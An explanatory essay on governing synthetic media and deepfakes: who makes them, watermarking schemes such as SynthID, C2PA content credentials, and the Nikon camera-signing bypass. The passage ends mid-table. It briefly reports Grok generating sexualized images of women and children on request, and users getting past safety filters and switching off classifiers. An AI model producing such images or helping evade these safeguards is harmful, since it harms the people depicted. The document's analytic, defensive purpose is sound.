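# Content Provenance and Likeness Consent When Anyone Can Make Synthetic Media

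## Who makes synthetic media, and the tools meant to govern it

Synthetic media are images, video or audio that AI has generated or substantially altered. The term covers both a birthday card generated from a text prompt and a fake phone call in a president's voice. Much of the argument about synthetic media concerns digital replicas, which are realistic computer-made imitations of an identifiable person's face or voice. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, gives its members much the same definition in *A.I. Digital Replicas* (2024). A voice clone is a replica of the voice alone. "Deepfake" is the everyday word for a replica made to deceive people, or made without the permission of the person imitated.

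A wholly invented performer, with a face and voice that belong to nobody, is synthetic media but not a digital replica. Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, SAG-AFTRA's national executive director, explained in TheWrap's *SAG-AFTRA Members Ratify New Contract With Over 91% Approval* that a replica is based on a real performer, whose consent the producer needs and whom it has to pay. When the performer is invented, there is no obvious person to ask for consent.

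Until about 2022, making a photorealistic fake of a particular person took skill, time or both. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) traces how quickly that changed once good image generators became available for download. Lawmakers, companies and standards bodies have proposed four main tools: watermarks on AI output, signed records of where a file came from, laws that require consent for digital replicas, and removal by platforms. Each tool requires someone to act, and who made the media strongly affects whether that party can be identified and found, and whether they have any reason to act.

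### A studio and a stranger

The contract that SAG-AFTRA members ratified in 2026 governs digital replicas of actors in union television series. The Association of Talent Agents lists the terms in *ATA Excerpted Summary 2026 TV/Theatrical Tentative Agreement* (2026). A studio must have a business reason it can state before it asks to scan anyone. The same obligations apply if it builds a replica from ordinary footage without a scan. It must limit access to people with a legitimate business need. If it sells the replica, it remains responsible for it unless the union approves the buyer and the buyer accepts the same duties in writing. On productions that start shooting from July 2027, the studio will also need consent before it uses a replica to dub the actor into another language, which the previous contract did not require.

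By the time a scene with a digital replica airs, four or five organisations have had a reason of their own to check that the actor agreed. Netflix expects its production partners to declare any use of generative AI and forbids digital replicas without consent, as TVBEurope reported in *Netflix publishes GenAI guidance for creators*. Distributors want the producer to carry errors-and-omissions insurance, which pays out when someone sues over what is in a film. The insurers look for a written release from every recognizable living person, as the broker Winnie Wong explained in the International Documentary Association's *Quick, I just got a distribution deal*. In advertising, Denise Gilmartin of the trade body AICP advises that an agency ordering a replica should vouch that it has permission and cover the production company's losses if it doesn't.

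Someone at home with a gaming computer could also generate the same actor's face, using an open-weight model, meaning one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. When Stability AI released its image generator Stable Diffusion to the public in 2022, it said the model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion Public Release* says that the license made users responsible for ethical and legal use, and that the package included a safety classifier whose settings users could readily adjust. Kamachee and colleagues call such license terms effectively unenforceable, and point out that anyone who had downloaded the system could switch the classifier off. A month after the release, a technique called DreamBooth let people teach a model a particular face from three to five pictures.

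The second story involves no union, insurer or distributor. Nobody asked for a release, and an actor who comes across the result may not know whom to contact.

A small maker is an individual or tiny firm that produces synthetic media without a studio's contracts, lawyers or public identity. Many small makers produce only harmless work. Dispersed production means that synthetic media comes from very many small makers, which makes rulemaking difficult because a rule needs someone who can be held responsible.

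### Four stages

A piece of synthetic media has a history, and somebody could step in at four points along it:

1. *Training a base model*, the general-purpose generator on which everything later builds.
2. *Adapting or hosting it.* Adapting usually means making a fine-tune, a version with extra training, for example to reproduce one person's face or voice. Hosting means offering models for download, or running one on a server for other people to use.
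3. *Using it* to make a particular image, clip or recording.
4. *Distributing the result*, on a social network, a specialist website, a messaging group or the telephone.

Synthetic media is concentrated in a few hands at some stages and dispersed at others. Training a photorealistic video model is expensive, and Kamachee and colleagues find that most of the sexual AI video in the communities they studied was made with a few open-weight model families, chiefly Alibaba's Wan. Adapting a model is far cheaper, so many more people do it, but they mostly post their work on a few model-sharing sites such as Civitai and Hugging Face. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) reports that a small group of developers often makes the fine-tunes that imitate real people. Almost anyone can use the models. Distribution is split between a few enormous platforms and many small sites and private chats.

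Training is concentrated among the makers of the best models, but those may not be the only models that matter. *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* (Ding and Suresh, 2025) describes an older family of face-swapping programs, such as DeepFaceLab, that independent programmers wrote and gave away. DeepFaceLab's training set was about 28,000 times smaller than Stable Diffusion's. Viewers can often tell that the output is fake, but it still does harm.

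A duty on the company that trains a model also has to take effect before release, because the company can't control the copies afterwards. Hosts have a similar problem. When Civitai banned models of real people in April 2025, users copied thousands of them to Hugging Face (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026, *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole*).

In January 2024 the political consultant Steve Kramer wrote a script for a fake message from President Biden, and an acquaintance turned it into speech for $150 with software on the website of ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning start-up. A calling firm then made 9,581 calls to potential voters in New Hampshire. The *Forfeiture Order* (2024) of the FCC, the American telecoms regulator, describes how the calls were traced. Lingo Telecom, the first carrier to handle some of the calls, named the company that had passed them to it. That company named the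 calling firm, whose client was Kramer. In this case one company hosted the software, one person used it, and a short chain of businesses distributed the calls, and all of them had records. If the acquaintance had run a downloaded voice model instead, no hosting company would have had an account to look up, but the phone records would still have led to Kramer.

### Five kinds of maker

The *studio* category covers makers of synthetic media that have contracts. It includes broadcasters and advertising agencies because, like studios, they have insurers and lawyers and can't easily disappear.

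A *large hosted service* runs a generator on its own servers, and so controls every output. One example is OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, which came out a few months before Stable Diffusion. OpenAI filtered sexual content from the training data, blocked explicit prompts and celebrity names, required users to register, and suspended suspicious accounts. Researchers later got some sexual images past these safeguards, but Kamachee and colleagues know of no evidence that anyone used DALL-E 2 at scale to make intimate images of particular people. Hosting a generator helps prevent abuse only if the company uses its control over the outputs. In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, began producing sexualized images of women and children in reply to requests on the social network X, at a rate that reached thousands an hour. X limited the chatbot to paying subscribers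 on 9 January, but journalists found that free users could still reach the same model through Grok's website and app.

The *small commercial service* sells an app or website built on another firm's model. Policy writers call such firms downstream developers. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (2025) warns that they can modify a model in ways that raise its risks, and that their number keeps growing. Many sell ordinary products, but the notorious ones sell nudify tools, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude within minutes. The sellers rarely reveal whose model they use, and Ding and colleagues knew of no study that had traced the link. This leaves an accountability gap for regulators who want to trace a tool back to the model's developer.

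The *hobbyist with an open-weight model* works at home, usually unpaid, and often shares fine-tunes and advice with other hobbyists. Nobody supervises these makers, and they are the hardest to generalise about because illustrators and people making sexual images of their classmates use the same software and forums.

Criminal groups make synthetic media to defraud, extort or abuse people. The FCC has warned that a cloned voice can convince someone that a relative needs them to act immediately. In early 2025, police made dozens of arrests connected to an international online community of hundreds of members devoted to AI-generated child sexual abuse material.

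These five kinds of maker differ more in what they have to lose and who can find them than in the software they use. A criminal, for example, can rent a hosted service. Kramer fits none of the five very well, because he was a known professional who paid an acquaintance to use a legitimate company's product for an illegal campaign.

The EU's AI Act distinguishes providers, who put AI systems on the market, from deployers, who use them under their own authority. According to *A clear lens on AI*, by the law firm Bird & Bird, Article 50 requires providers to mark AI output in a machine-readable form and deployers to disclose deepfakes, except when they use AI in a personal, non-professional activity. A hobbyist who makes a deepfake for private amusement therefore doesn't have to disclose it.

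### The four tools

Two of the tools concern provenance, meaning checkable information about where a file came from and how it has changed since. One is the watermark, a signal hidden in the content itself. *Secure and Robust Watermarking for AI-generated Images* (Cao, Li and colleagues, 2025) divides watermarking into embedding, when the generator or its operator adds the signal, and verification, when someone extracts it and checks it against a reference or a secret key. The paper also counts visible marks as watermarks, but a notice that people can see or hear is better called a label.

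Content Credentials are a cryptographically signed record of origin and edits attached to a file. The standard belongs to the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a non-profit body. C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) compares the record to a tamper-evident packet that travels with the file. People often confuse Content Credentials with watermarks. A screenshot can remove the credentials, while a watermark is designed to survive a screenshot but can hold very little information.

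The remaining tools are legal. Consent laws give people a say over digital replicas of themselves. Notice and removal requires intermediaries (the platforms, hosts, search engines, app stores and payment firms between maker and viewer) to take content down after a valid request.

| Tool | What it does | Who must act | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark, sometimes with a label | Hides a signal in AI output that a matching detector can find | Whoever trains or runs the generator; later, a platform that looks for the signal | Training or hosting; checks at distribution |
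| Content Credentials (C2PA) | Attach a signed record of origin and edits | Makers of cameras, editing software and generators; people who use them; platforms that keep and show the record | Use; checks at distribution |
| Consent law for digital replicas | Lets people refuse or license an imitation of their face or voice | Whoever makes or publishes the replica must get permission; the person copied, or a public authority, must enforce | Mostly use and distribution |
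| Notice and removal | Gets content taken down | The person depicted finds and reports it; the platform removes it | Distribution |

The tools in these rows address different problems. Marks and records help a viewer who wonders whether something is real. They do much less about nonconsensual intimate imagery, which is sexual images of a person, real or synthetic, shared without their consent. Ding and Suresh note that makers of such images often stamp them "FAKE" already, which does nothing for the woman pictured. She needs tools that deal with permission and removal.

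American law on these images focuses mainly on the last two stages. The federal TAKE IT DOWN Act, whose removal duty took effect in May 2026, gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a report. Ding and colleagues read 63 laws from 44 states and found that the vast majority target individuals who create, solicit or share the images, while only five explicitly cover a technology company or its product.

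### A short history

The word "deepfake" comes from a Reddit user of that name, who in 2017 used open-source code to paste the face of the actor Gal Gadot onto a pornographic video. Cole (2017) wrote in *Use of accessible, open-source AI to create fake pornography raises concerns* that the video wouldn't fool anyone who looked closely. In January 2018 another user posted FakeApp, which made such videos far easier to produce. Reddit banned the genre soon afterwards, as DW reported in *Reddit bans "deepfake" porn*, and many of the makers moved to a site of their own. OpenAI opened DALL-E 2 in April 2022 but kept the model on its servers. By contrast, when Stability AI launched Stable Diffusion on 22 August, "they released the whole thing", as Willison (2022) put it in *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*. ElevenLabs launched a test version of its voice-cloning tool in January 2023, and Vice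 found that members of the message board 4chan appeared to have used it almost at once to make a voice like Emma Watson's read from *Mein Kampf*. Fake clips of Biden, Hillary Clinton and Bill Gates were also circulating, according to Fortune's *Artificial intelligence makes voice cloning easy* (2023). A year later, two days before the New Hampshire primary, Kramer's calls used a voice like Biden's to tell Democrats to save their vote for November.

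## The case for marking AI output where it is made

Supporters of watermarking want the companies that host generators to mark every synthetic image, clip or recording when it is made, before anyone can share it, whoever the user is.

### How a mark gets into an image

Google's watermarking system, SynthID, marks images after they are generated. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes its two neural networks. The encoder makes small changes to an image's pixels, and the decoder scores any image for whether those changes are present. In training, the decoder learns to tell marked images from unmarked ones, while a limit on the encoder keeps each marked image close to the original. The researchers also alter the images during training in ways that phones and apps do, such as compression, resizing and filtering, so the networks learn to use signals that survive this processing.

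A more visible mark is easier to detect and can hold more information. A logo stamped across the middle of a picture would be very reliable, but nobody would want it, so most of the work goes into hiding the mark. Gowal and colleagues tested their own ability to pick out the marked version when it was shown beside the original. They aimed to score within ten points of 50%, the score expected from guessing. Outside raters saw only one version and looked for flaws. Black-and-white pictures, logos and sparse drawings gave the most trouble because they have little texture to hide a signal in.

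Some marks only show that a file is AI-made, while others also carry a short message, such as a code for the model, the user or the date. Cao and colleagues describe the usual parts of a system that carries a message. A coding step adds redundancy to the message so that a detector can still recover it when a few bits have flipped. A secret key then determines how the encoded bits become a pattern in the image. The method can be public as long as the key stays secret. In SynthID, the message lets Google tell its own models apart without building a separate detector for each.

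Other systems add the mark during generation. Many image generators are latent diffusion models, which start from random noise and clean it up over many steps. They work on a compressed version of the picture, called a latent, which a final network, the latent decoder, expands into a full-size image. This process offers two obvious places for a mark.

One place to add the mark is the model itself. The developer fine-tunes part of the model, often the latent decoder, until every picture it produces contains a fixed message. In Stable Signature, a method from 2023, the developer first trains a network to read the message, then adjusts the latent decoder until that network finds the message in each output while the pictures look the same as before.

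The operator can also put the mark in the starting noise, by drawing the noise in a pattern set by a secret key. Without the key, the pattern looks like any other noise. The model then generates a picture as usual. To check a picture, the detector runs the generation process backwards to estimate the starting noise, then compares that with the pattern. Marking the noise can leave the quality of each picture untouched, although Gowal and colleagues note that it risks making the pictures less varied.

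Google considered marking during generation and decided against it, mostly for practical reasons. A mark that belongs to one model needs a new detector whenever the model changes, and Google wanted a single scheme for all its generators, including future ones. Detection that runs a diffusion process backwards is also slow. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to run orders of magnitude more often than marking, because social networks, search engines and companies collecting training data may want to check most of what they handle. Marking afterwards is easy to update and turn off, which suits Google but becomes a problem when other people run the generator.

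### Reading a mark is a statistical test

A detector for an n-bit message extracts n bits from a file and counts how many match the expected message. A genuine photograph contains no message, so the extracted bits are effectively random and about half match by chance. In a marked file nearly all match, though editing may have flipped a few. The detector declares a mark when at least k bits match, and someone has to choose the threshold k.

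The chance that a genuine file passes by luck is

P(false alarm) = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n bits match.

If a test flags any file whose bits match a 48-bit message in at least 41 places, it will sometimes flag a file by chance. Of the 2⁴⁸ (about 281 trillion) possible 48-bit strings, about 87.8 million match in at least 41 places, or about 3 in 10 million. A platform that ran this test on a billion genuine files would wrongly flag roughly 300 of them.

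Moving the threshold greatly changes the number of false flags and also changes how many marked files the detector catches. The last two columns of this table assume that each bit has the same independent chance of surviving whatever happened to the file.

| Bits that must match, out of 48 | False flags per billion genuine files | Marked files caught if 90% of bits survive | Marked files caught if 80% of bits survive |
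|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | about 359,000 | 99.9% | 85% |
| 41 | about 312 | 90% | 23% |
| 44 | fewer than 1 | 47% | 2% |

So a detector that almost never accuses a genuine photo will miss a lot of marked files that have had a rough journey.

The formula is also optimistic. It treats the bits from an unmarked image as fair, independent coin flips, but a neural network's output may not behave that way. Gowal and colleagues point out that researchers often calculate very low false-alarm rates from assumptions like these, and that such figures have turned out to be misleading. They prefer to run the detector on a large set of real unmarked files and count the false alarms. Confirming a rate of 3 in 10 million this way would require testing tens of millions of images to see even a handful of false alarms.

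Google's published benchmark uses a much looser setting. *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the version of SynthID offered to partners found 99.72% of marks under the hardest alterations in the test, compared with 83.37% for the next best method. Both figures allow a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, which would mean a million false flags per billion genuine files. Researchers pick such a rate to compare methods, and the public detector may use a different one. Google gives no accuracy figures for the public detector, but acknowledges in its guidance that it can, in very rare cases, find a mark in a file that never had one.

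A hit is therefore strong evidence that AI was used, but a miss is only weak evidence that it wasn't, because the file may come from a generator that doesn't use SynthID or editing may have weakened the signal. Even with a hit, the detector can't distinguish a wholly generated picture from a real photograph that someone touched up with AI, as Constantin (2026) notes in *Google opens SynthID Detector to all to spot AI images, video, audio*.

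### Why text is harder

Text has far less room for a hidden signal than an image. InfoQ's *Major Frontier Model Providers Adopt Watermarking Tech to Comply with EU Regulation* describes the usual method of watermarking text. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, picking each from a list of likely next tokens. At each step, a secret key combined with the preceding tokens splits the vocabulary into a "green" set and a "red" set, and the system makes the model slightly more likely to pick green tokens. Readers would not notice, but a detector with the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens.

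Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step and the nudge raises the green share of the text to 65%. A 60-token message, about two or three sentences, would have 39 green tokens, compared with the 30 expected by chance. Unmarked writing would reach 39 by luck more than once in a hundred messages, which is far too often to support an accusation. At 600 tokens, marked text would have 390 green tokens against an expected 300, and unmarked writing would reach 390 by luck less than once in a trillion messages.

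Predictable text is hard to mark at any length. After "the capital of France is" there is only one sensible next word, whatever its colour. Code and standard forms contain many such passages. Where there is a real choice of words, the nudge seems to make little difference to users. Columbia Journalism Review reports that Google compared feedback on nearly 20 million replies from its Gemini chatbot and found users as satisfied with marked text as with unmarked. Anthropic now marks text from Claude models released since 2 August 2026, and OpenAI began marking text in the EU in October.

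### How far SynthID has spread

Google first offered SynthID in August 2023 as a test for some business customers of Imagen, its image generator. By Google's own count, the amount of marked content has grown quickly since then. The figures below come from Google's *SynthID Detector*, Google's *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app*, Ars Technica's *Google's SynthID AI watermarking tech is being adopted by OpenAI, Nvidia* (2026) and, for October 2026, Constantin.

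| Date | Google's running total |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | over 10 billion pieces of content |
| November 2025 | over 20 billion pieces of content |
| May 2026 | 100 billion images and videos, plus 60,000 years of audio |
| October 2026 | over 180 billion images and videos, plus 240,000 years of audio |

The last two rows imply that Google was marking about 570 million images and videos a day over that summer. In October, people were making about a million checks a day through Google's search engine, the Gemini app and the Chrome browser. That is one check for every several hundred new files, so people checking files themselves won't cover much of the total. For marks to matter at this scale, platforms will have to read them automatically. These figures don't show whether they do.

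The bigger change in 2026 was that Google's competitors adopted its SynthID watermark. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API, which other firms use to build on its models, would carry SynthID. OpenAI also kept the Content Credentials it had been attaching to its images since 2024, which hold more detail than the watermark. It added SynthID to its audio at the end of July.

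The partners InfoQ (2026) lists include Nvidia, which planned to use SynthID in its Cosmos models; the South Korean internet company Kakao; and ElevenLabs, whose software produced the fake Biden message in 2024. By July, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* (Massin, 2026) also named Apple as a partner.

For a while, anyone checking a file had to guess which company had made it. Simons (2026) explains in *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* that the Gemini app recognised only Google's marks, and OpenAI's checker recognised only OpenAI's. In October, Google opened a public website that reads marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao, with Apple to follow. At launch, it did not read marks from ElevenLabs.

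Other large companies have not joined. The EBU (2026), the association of European public broadcasters, reviewed the detectors that appeared over the summer of 2026 and found that Meta uses its own watermark, Content Seal, with its own checker. TikTok's checker covers only tools from its owner, ByteDance. A journalist with a suspicious picture may still need to visit several sites, and none of them will flag a picture from a model whose output isn't marked.

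### The argument for marking by default

Supporters point out that millions of people may make synthetic media, but they depend on far fewer generators because training a good one is expensive. A rule or practice that covers the company behind a generator therefore covers everyone who uses it. For example, since OpenAI began marking images made through its API, a two-person firm that sells a greeting-card app built on OpenAI's image model sends out marked pictures without having had to write any code, hire a lawyer or even hear about the change.

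Marking at the source works only where the small firm rents the model. Most makers of the sexual AI video that Kamachee and colleagues studied also depend on a few model families, but they can run their own copies. Nudify sellers don't disclose which models they use, so nobody can say how many of them this marking would cover.

Watermarking by default also covers output from people who would never have labelled it. Most users aren't trying to fool anyone. They forget to add a label, or it doesn't occur to them that a picture might travel further than the group chat they made it for. If the tool adds a watermark when it makes the picture, the mark is already there when a harmless joke turns up a week later as news.

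Many people who mean to deceive are careless. In July 2026 a hoax image of Mitch McConnell, an American senator who had been in hospital the month before, spread across several platforms. The Next Web's *Google's SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* reports that the watermark was still readable after people had screenshotted and reshared the picture. Whoever made the image used a generator that marks its output, and either didn't know about the watermark or didn't care that it was there.

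Serious supporters of marking do not claim that it will stop a careful and determined liar. An editorial in the journal *Nature*, quoted by Columbia Journalism Review, called it "comparatively easy for a determined individual to remove a watermark" from text, and there is a theoretical argument that no watermark can withstand every attacker. Gowal and colleagues say that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive. Supporters argue that if most synthetic media comes from people who make no effort to hide it, marking is worth doing even if every skilled forger escapes.

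I think this is right, but the value of catching careless people depends on the kind of harm. A fake news photo spreads in public, so one person with a detector can expose it for everybody. A fake phone call reaches one person at a time, and the New Hampshire voters who got one in 2024 would have had to record it and upload it somewhere to check it. Most would have hung up before doing that.

The main alternative to marking AI output where it is made is a classifier, a program that looks for the statistical traces AI tends to leave and needs no cooperation from the generator. Nvidia sells one for video to newsrooms, and the EBU's reviewers had mixed results with the demonstration version. Gowal and colleagues expect detection to get harder as generators improve, since a classifier depends on flaws that developers are working to remove. A watermark doesn't depend on those flaws, and it can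 also show which company's model made a file, which a classifier usually can't.

The last part of the argument is about cost. Google needed years and a large team to build a watermark that people can't see, that survives being passed through several apps and that rarely causes detection errors. A small company won't repeat that work, but it can offer much the same protection as a large one if it can adopt an existing mark and rely on a detector that someone else maintains. Google has released its text-marking code for anyone to use, and Science News Explores' *Google now adds watermarks to all its AI-generated content* quotes Junfeng Yang, a Columbia University computer scientist who didn't work on it, calling Google's adoption of the mark "really significant". A common mark would also let a small forum check content with one detector instead of the dozens it would need if every generator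 had its own mark.

Only part of the saving is available for now. Google bans automated bulk checking on its public website, so a forum can't use the site to screen uploads. OpenAI lets other developers build its checker into their products, but the checker covers only files from OpenAI's own tools.

### Marks built into open weights

The main technical objection is that whoever runs a model also controls its marking step. When the encoder is a separate program that marks finished pictures, a person with a downloaded model can leave it out, just as Stable Diffusion's users could switch off its safety classifier. The same problem applies to text, because people who run a language model themselves control how it picks each word.

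Researchers have responded by putting the mark in the weights, the numbers that make up the model. *OpenMarkX* (2025) does this for language models. The owner trains the mark in before release, so the model produces marked text when someone runs it in the ordinary way, with no separate step to leave out. But people usually modify open models by training them further, merging them with other models or compressing them to fit a smaller computer, and every change to the weights can disturb the mark.

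*OpenMarkX* tested blending. After an equal mix of two sets of weights, its mark had an AUC of 0.87, compared with 0.79 for the earlier method. AUC is the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen marked text above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The improvement is real but less reassuring than it sounds, because AUC averages over every possible threshold, and a detector for public use has to work at the strictest ones. Gowal and colleagues dropped the measure for this reason.

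*OpenStamp* (2026) uses a more demanding test, the share of marked text that a detector finds when it may wrongly flag 1% of unmarked text. It applies that test after further training on about 60 million tokens of web text, after training to follow instructions, and after compression. The choice of test matters because, according to a 2025 finding it cites, instruction training can leave a mark strong in general prose but weaken it in the model's answers to instructions, which are what most people want from a chatbot. A 1% false-alarm rate is still a research setting, since it would produce ten million false flags across a billion genuine documents.

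For images, much depends on where in the model the mark is placed. *Learning to Watermark in the Latent Space of Generative Models* (2026) trained a mark into the generator, the part that turns noise into a latent, and then adapted the model with 50 unmarked pictures, roughly as a hobbyist might. With gentle training, the detector still read 82% of the bits correctly in one type of model and 76% in another. In the earlier example of a 48-bit mark with a threshold of 41, the detector would find the mark in only about a third of the pictures at 82%, and in about one in twelve at 76%.

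The same work found that changes to the generator did not affect a mark in the latent decoder. This is the most encouraging result for open models, because people who teach a model a new face or style usually retrain the generator, not the latent decoder. Their fine-tunes would then keep the mark without their doing anything, which is the same advantage that a hosted service has. But this protects only against accidental removal, because someone who wants to remove the mark has a copy of the latent decoder and can alter it.

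How well a mark survives retraining also depends on the length of its message. *Dynamics-Level Watermarking of Flow Matching Models with Random Codes* (2026) tested marks in a small model that generates thumbnail-sized images. A short message survived gentle retraining intact but weakened under stronger retraining, while a longer one degraded under both. A developer who wants a mark to last may have to settle for one that identifies little more than the model family.

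So a mark in the weights can probably survive some of what hobbyists do to a model, provided the developer puts it in the right place and the mark carries little information. None of these experiments shows a mark surviving everything the owner of a copy might do. Copies of unmarked models that people have already downloaded will keep producing unmarked pictures for as long as anyone runs them.

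## The case for signing genuine recordings

Signing avoids the problem of models that don't mark their output, because it marks genuine recordings instead of fakes. Cameras, phones and newsrooms attach a signed record to what they record, and viewers learn to look for it. If that works, it matters little how many people can fake a flood or a president's voice, because none of them can produce the right signature.

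Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, told Fortune that signing genuine recordings makes deepfakes "a solvable problem". He compared it to the web's move from HTTP to the encrypted HTTPS, after which people grew suspicious of any bank whose site still used HTTP. flyingpenguin's *Cryptographic Provenance of C2PA Ain't Gonna Stop Deepfakes* recounts the remark and calls the comparison lazy. An article in the newsletter AI Frontiers similarly predicts that fabricated material will attract more scrutiny once cameras and microphones routinely sign what they record. Paquin (2025), who works on provenance at Microsoft, thinks "AI or not" has become a poor question because ordinary editing tools now use AI by default. He would rather ask where a file came from, who made it, and what has happened to it since.

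These arguments assume that most genuine recordings will carry a signature, but signed files are still rare. One argument for signing does not depend on wide adoption. *Content Credentials* (2025), by the NSA and its counterparts in Australia, Canada and Britain, points out that a fake of someone is harder to pass off when that person consistently signs their own media. A finance ministry that signs every video it releases would get this benefit even if nobody else signed anything, as long as journalists knew to check.

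### One photograph from shutter to viewer

When a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports Content Credentials, the camera also writes a record made up of assertions, which are statements about the file such as the time, the place and the camera model. The standard defines 20 kinds of assertion and requires two of them in every record (C2PA, 2025). One lists actions, in this case that the camera created the file. The other is a "hard binding", which ties the record to this file only.

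The hard binding uses a hash, a short code computed from the file's bytes. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different code. With a common 256-bit hash, an altered file would match by accident about once in 2²⁵⁶ tries, which is effectively never. Unlike a watermark detector, a hash check tolerates no wrong bits. As *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) points out, saving the picture again at lower quality breaks the match even if the two versions look identical.

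The camera then builds a claim, which ties the assertions together, and signs it with its private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but creating one requires the private key. If somebody later changes an assertion, the check fails.

A public key doesn't identify its owner, so the record includes a certificate from a certificate authority that vouches for the owner's identity. C2PA uses X.509, the certificate format also used for secure websites and signed PDFs, but keeps its own trust list of authorities. It admits authorities and products through its Conformance Program, which opened in June 2025. The certificate also shows which of two security levels the product reached. *Raising the bar for trust*, from the Adobe-led Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, names Google's Pixel 10 phone as the first device to reach the higher level.

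A signature on its own stops passing the check when its certificate expires. To prevent this, the camera can ask a time-stamping authority, over the internet, to confirm that the file and its record existed at that moment. If the camera has no signal, someone can add the time stamp later, provided the certificate hasn't expired.

A picture editor then crops the photo. Cropping changes the file's bytes, so the camera's hash no longer matches. The editing software writes and signs a new record containing a list of its actions and a hash of the cropped file. It includes the camera's record as an ingredient, of the type C2PA calls a parent. (The other types are components, such as a clip in a longer video, and inputs, such as a prompt to an image generator.) The software checks the camera's record when adding it and saves the result. A newspaper reader doesn't have the uncropped file, so she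 can't compute the camera's hash herself and relies on the software's check.

A reader can check the published picture by uploading it to a free website. The site recomputes the hash, tests the signature and follows the certificate back to an authority. It should also check whether that authority has revoked the certificate (cancelled it early), but C2PA makes this step optional. If every check passes and the signer is on the trust list, the result is "Trusted". If the record is intact but the signer isn't on the list, the result is only "Valid".

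### Reconnecting a file to a lost record

Many platforms resize pictures on upload, which often removes the provenance record. C2PA addresses this by keeping a second copy in an online repository and providing a way to find it from the file.

The signing tool can hide a watermark in the pixels, with an identifier that a checker uses to look up the stored record. The other method is a fingerprint, a code computed from how the picture looks, so that near-copies get similar codes. It adds nothing to the file and works much like the services that recognise a song from a few seconds of audio. Because fingerprinting finds near matches, C2PA recommends that a person review any record retrieved this way. The NSA mentions experiments that recovered records even from printed copies of pictures.

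These softer links are less exact than the hash. An attacker can craft an image whose fingerprint matches that of a genuine one, so that a lookup returns the genuine image's history. Somebody also has to run the repository for years. C2PA doesn't run one, and the companies that do can set their own privacy and retention policies.

In the Microsoft report *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) say that combining a signed record with a watermark is the way to validate media with high confidence. They also warn about "reversal" attacks, which make real media look synthetic or synthetic media look real. To discredit the flood picture, for example, someone could put it through an AI editor that changes a few pixels and adds an AI watermark.

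### What a valid signature proves

If the flood picture comes back as "Trusted", the reader knows that the holder of a particular key signed the record, that the protected part of the file hasn't changed since, and that a certificate authority on C2PA's list issued the signer's certificate. A valid time stamp also shows that the file existed by a certain date.

A valid signature doesn't tell a viewer whether a photograph was taken where the caption says, or whether the photographer staged the scene. The assertions are the signer's own statements, and C2PA does not assess whether they are true. A valid signature doesn't even mean that a camera was involved, since OpenAI attaches Content Credentials to ChatGPT images that identify them as AI-made.

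HTTPS is a fairly good comparison on this point. The lock in a browser shows that the visitor has reached the site named in the address bar over a private connection, but a fraudulent shop can have a lock too.

### The camera that signed a flying pug

A camera's signature is useful only if the camera doesn't sign pictures it didn't take. Nikon added signing to its Z6 III in August 2025, with firmware version 2.00, and said it wanted to protect people in the imaging industry from falsification.

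Within weeks, a photographer named Adam Horshack had found a way around the Nikon Z6 III's signing feature. PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported on 4 September that he owned two Z6 IIIs and had turned on signing in only one. He used the other to photograph a graphic he had made in Photoshop, which read "Hacked by Horshack!". He then moved the memory card to the signing camera and used its multiple-exposure mode, which lets a photographer lay a new exposure over a picture already on the card. The camera signed the result as if it had captured the whole image itself.

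That image was still a photograph of a screen. Horshack then wrote a program that put any digital image into Nikon's raw file format, and used the same trick to get a signature on an AI-generated picture of a pug flying a plane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can't Fully Solve the Z6 III's C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the signed picture as an exact digital copy of the AI image. By then Nikon had suspended its signing service, but that only stopped new users from installing certificates, and cameras that already had one kept it.

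Nikon apologised to its early adopters and told them that every certificate it had issued was invalid, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But revoking a certificate works only if checkers look up its status, and heise's *Photo news* noted that other checking sites still accepted the false images. Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, date the revocation to November 2025. Months later, they tested one of Horshack's AI images on two checkers that had passed C2PA's program. Adobe's checker reported a valid signature and Verifieddit reported an invalid one, but neither mentioned that Nikon had revoked the certificate.

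### The formal analysis

The bug was Nikon's, but the checkers behaved as they did because of the standard. Golaszewski and colleagues, most of them at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County (UMBC), carried out the first formal analysis of C2PA's core protocols. In a formal analysis, researchers model the protocol mathematically, along with an attacker who can intercept, alter and replay messages. A program, in this case CPSA, then works out what could have happened, given what one party has seen. If the camera and the checker can end up disagreeing about something important, such as the date, the design has a flaw that careful programming won't fix.

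The group had earlier modelled TLS, the protocol behind secure websites. UMBC's *Provenance and Authenticity Standards Assessment Working Group* describes the C2PA project as a search for weaknesses in a standard that already had known vulnerabilities. The group analysed version 2.2 of the specification, several checkers, and an early version of the Conformance Program.

Golaszewski and colleagues found that the C2PA specification makes only two security claims. They added three goals that they think any provenance system must meet, and concluded that C2PA fails all five.

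| Goal | Who set it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
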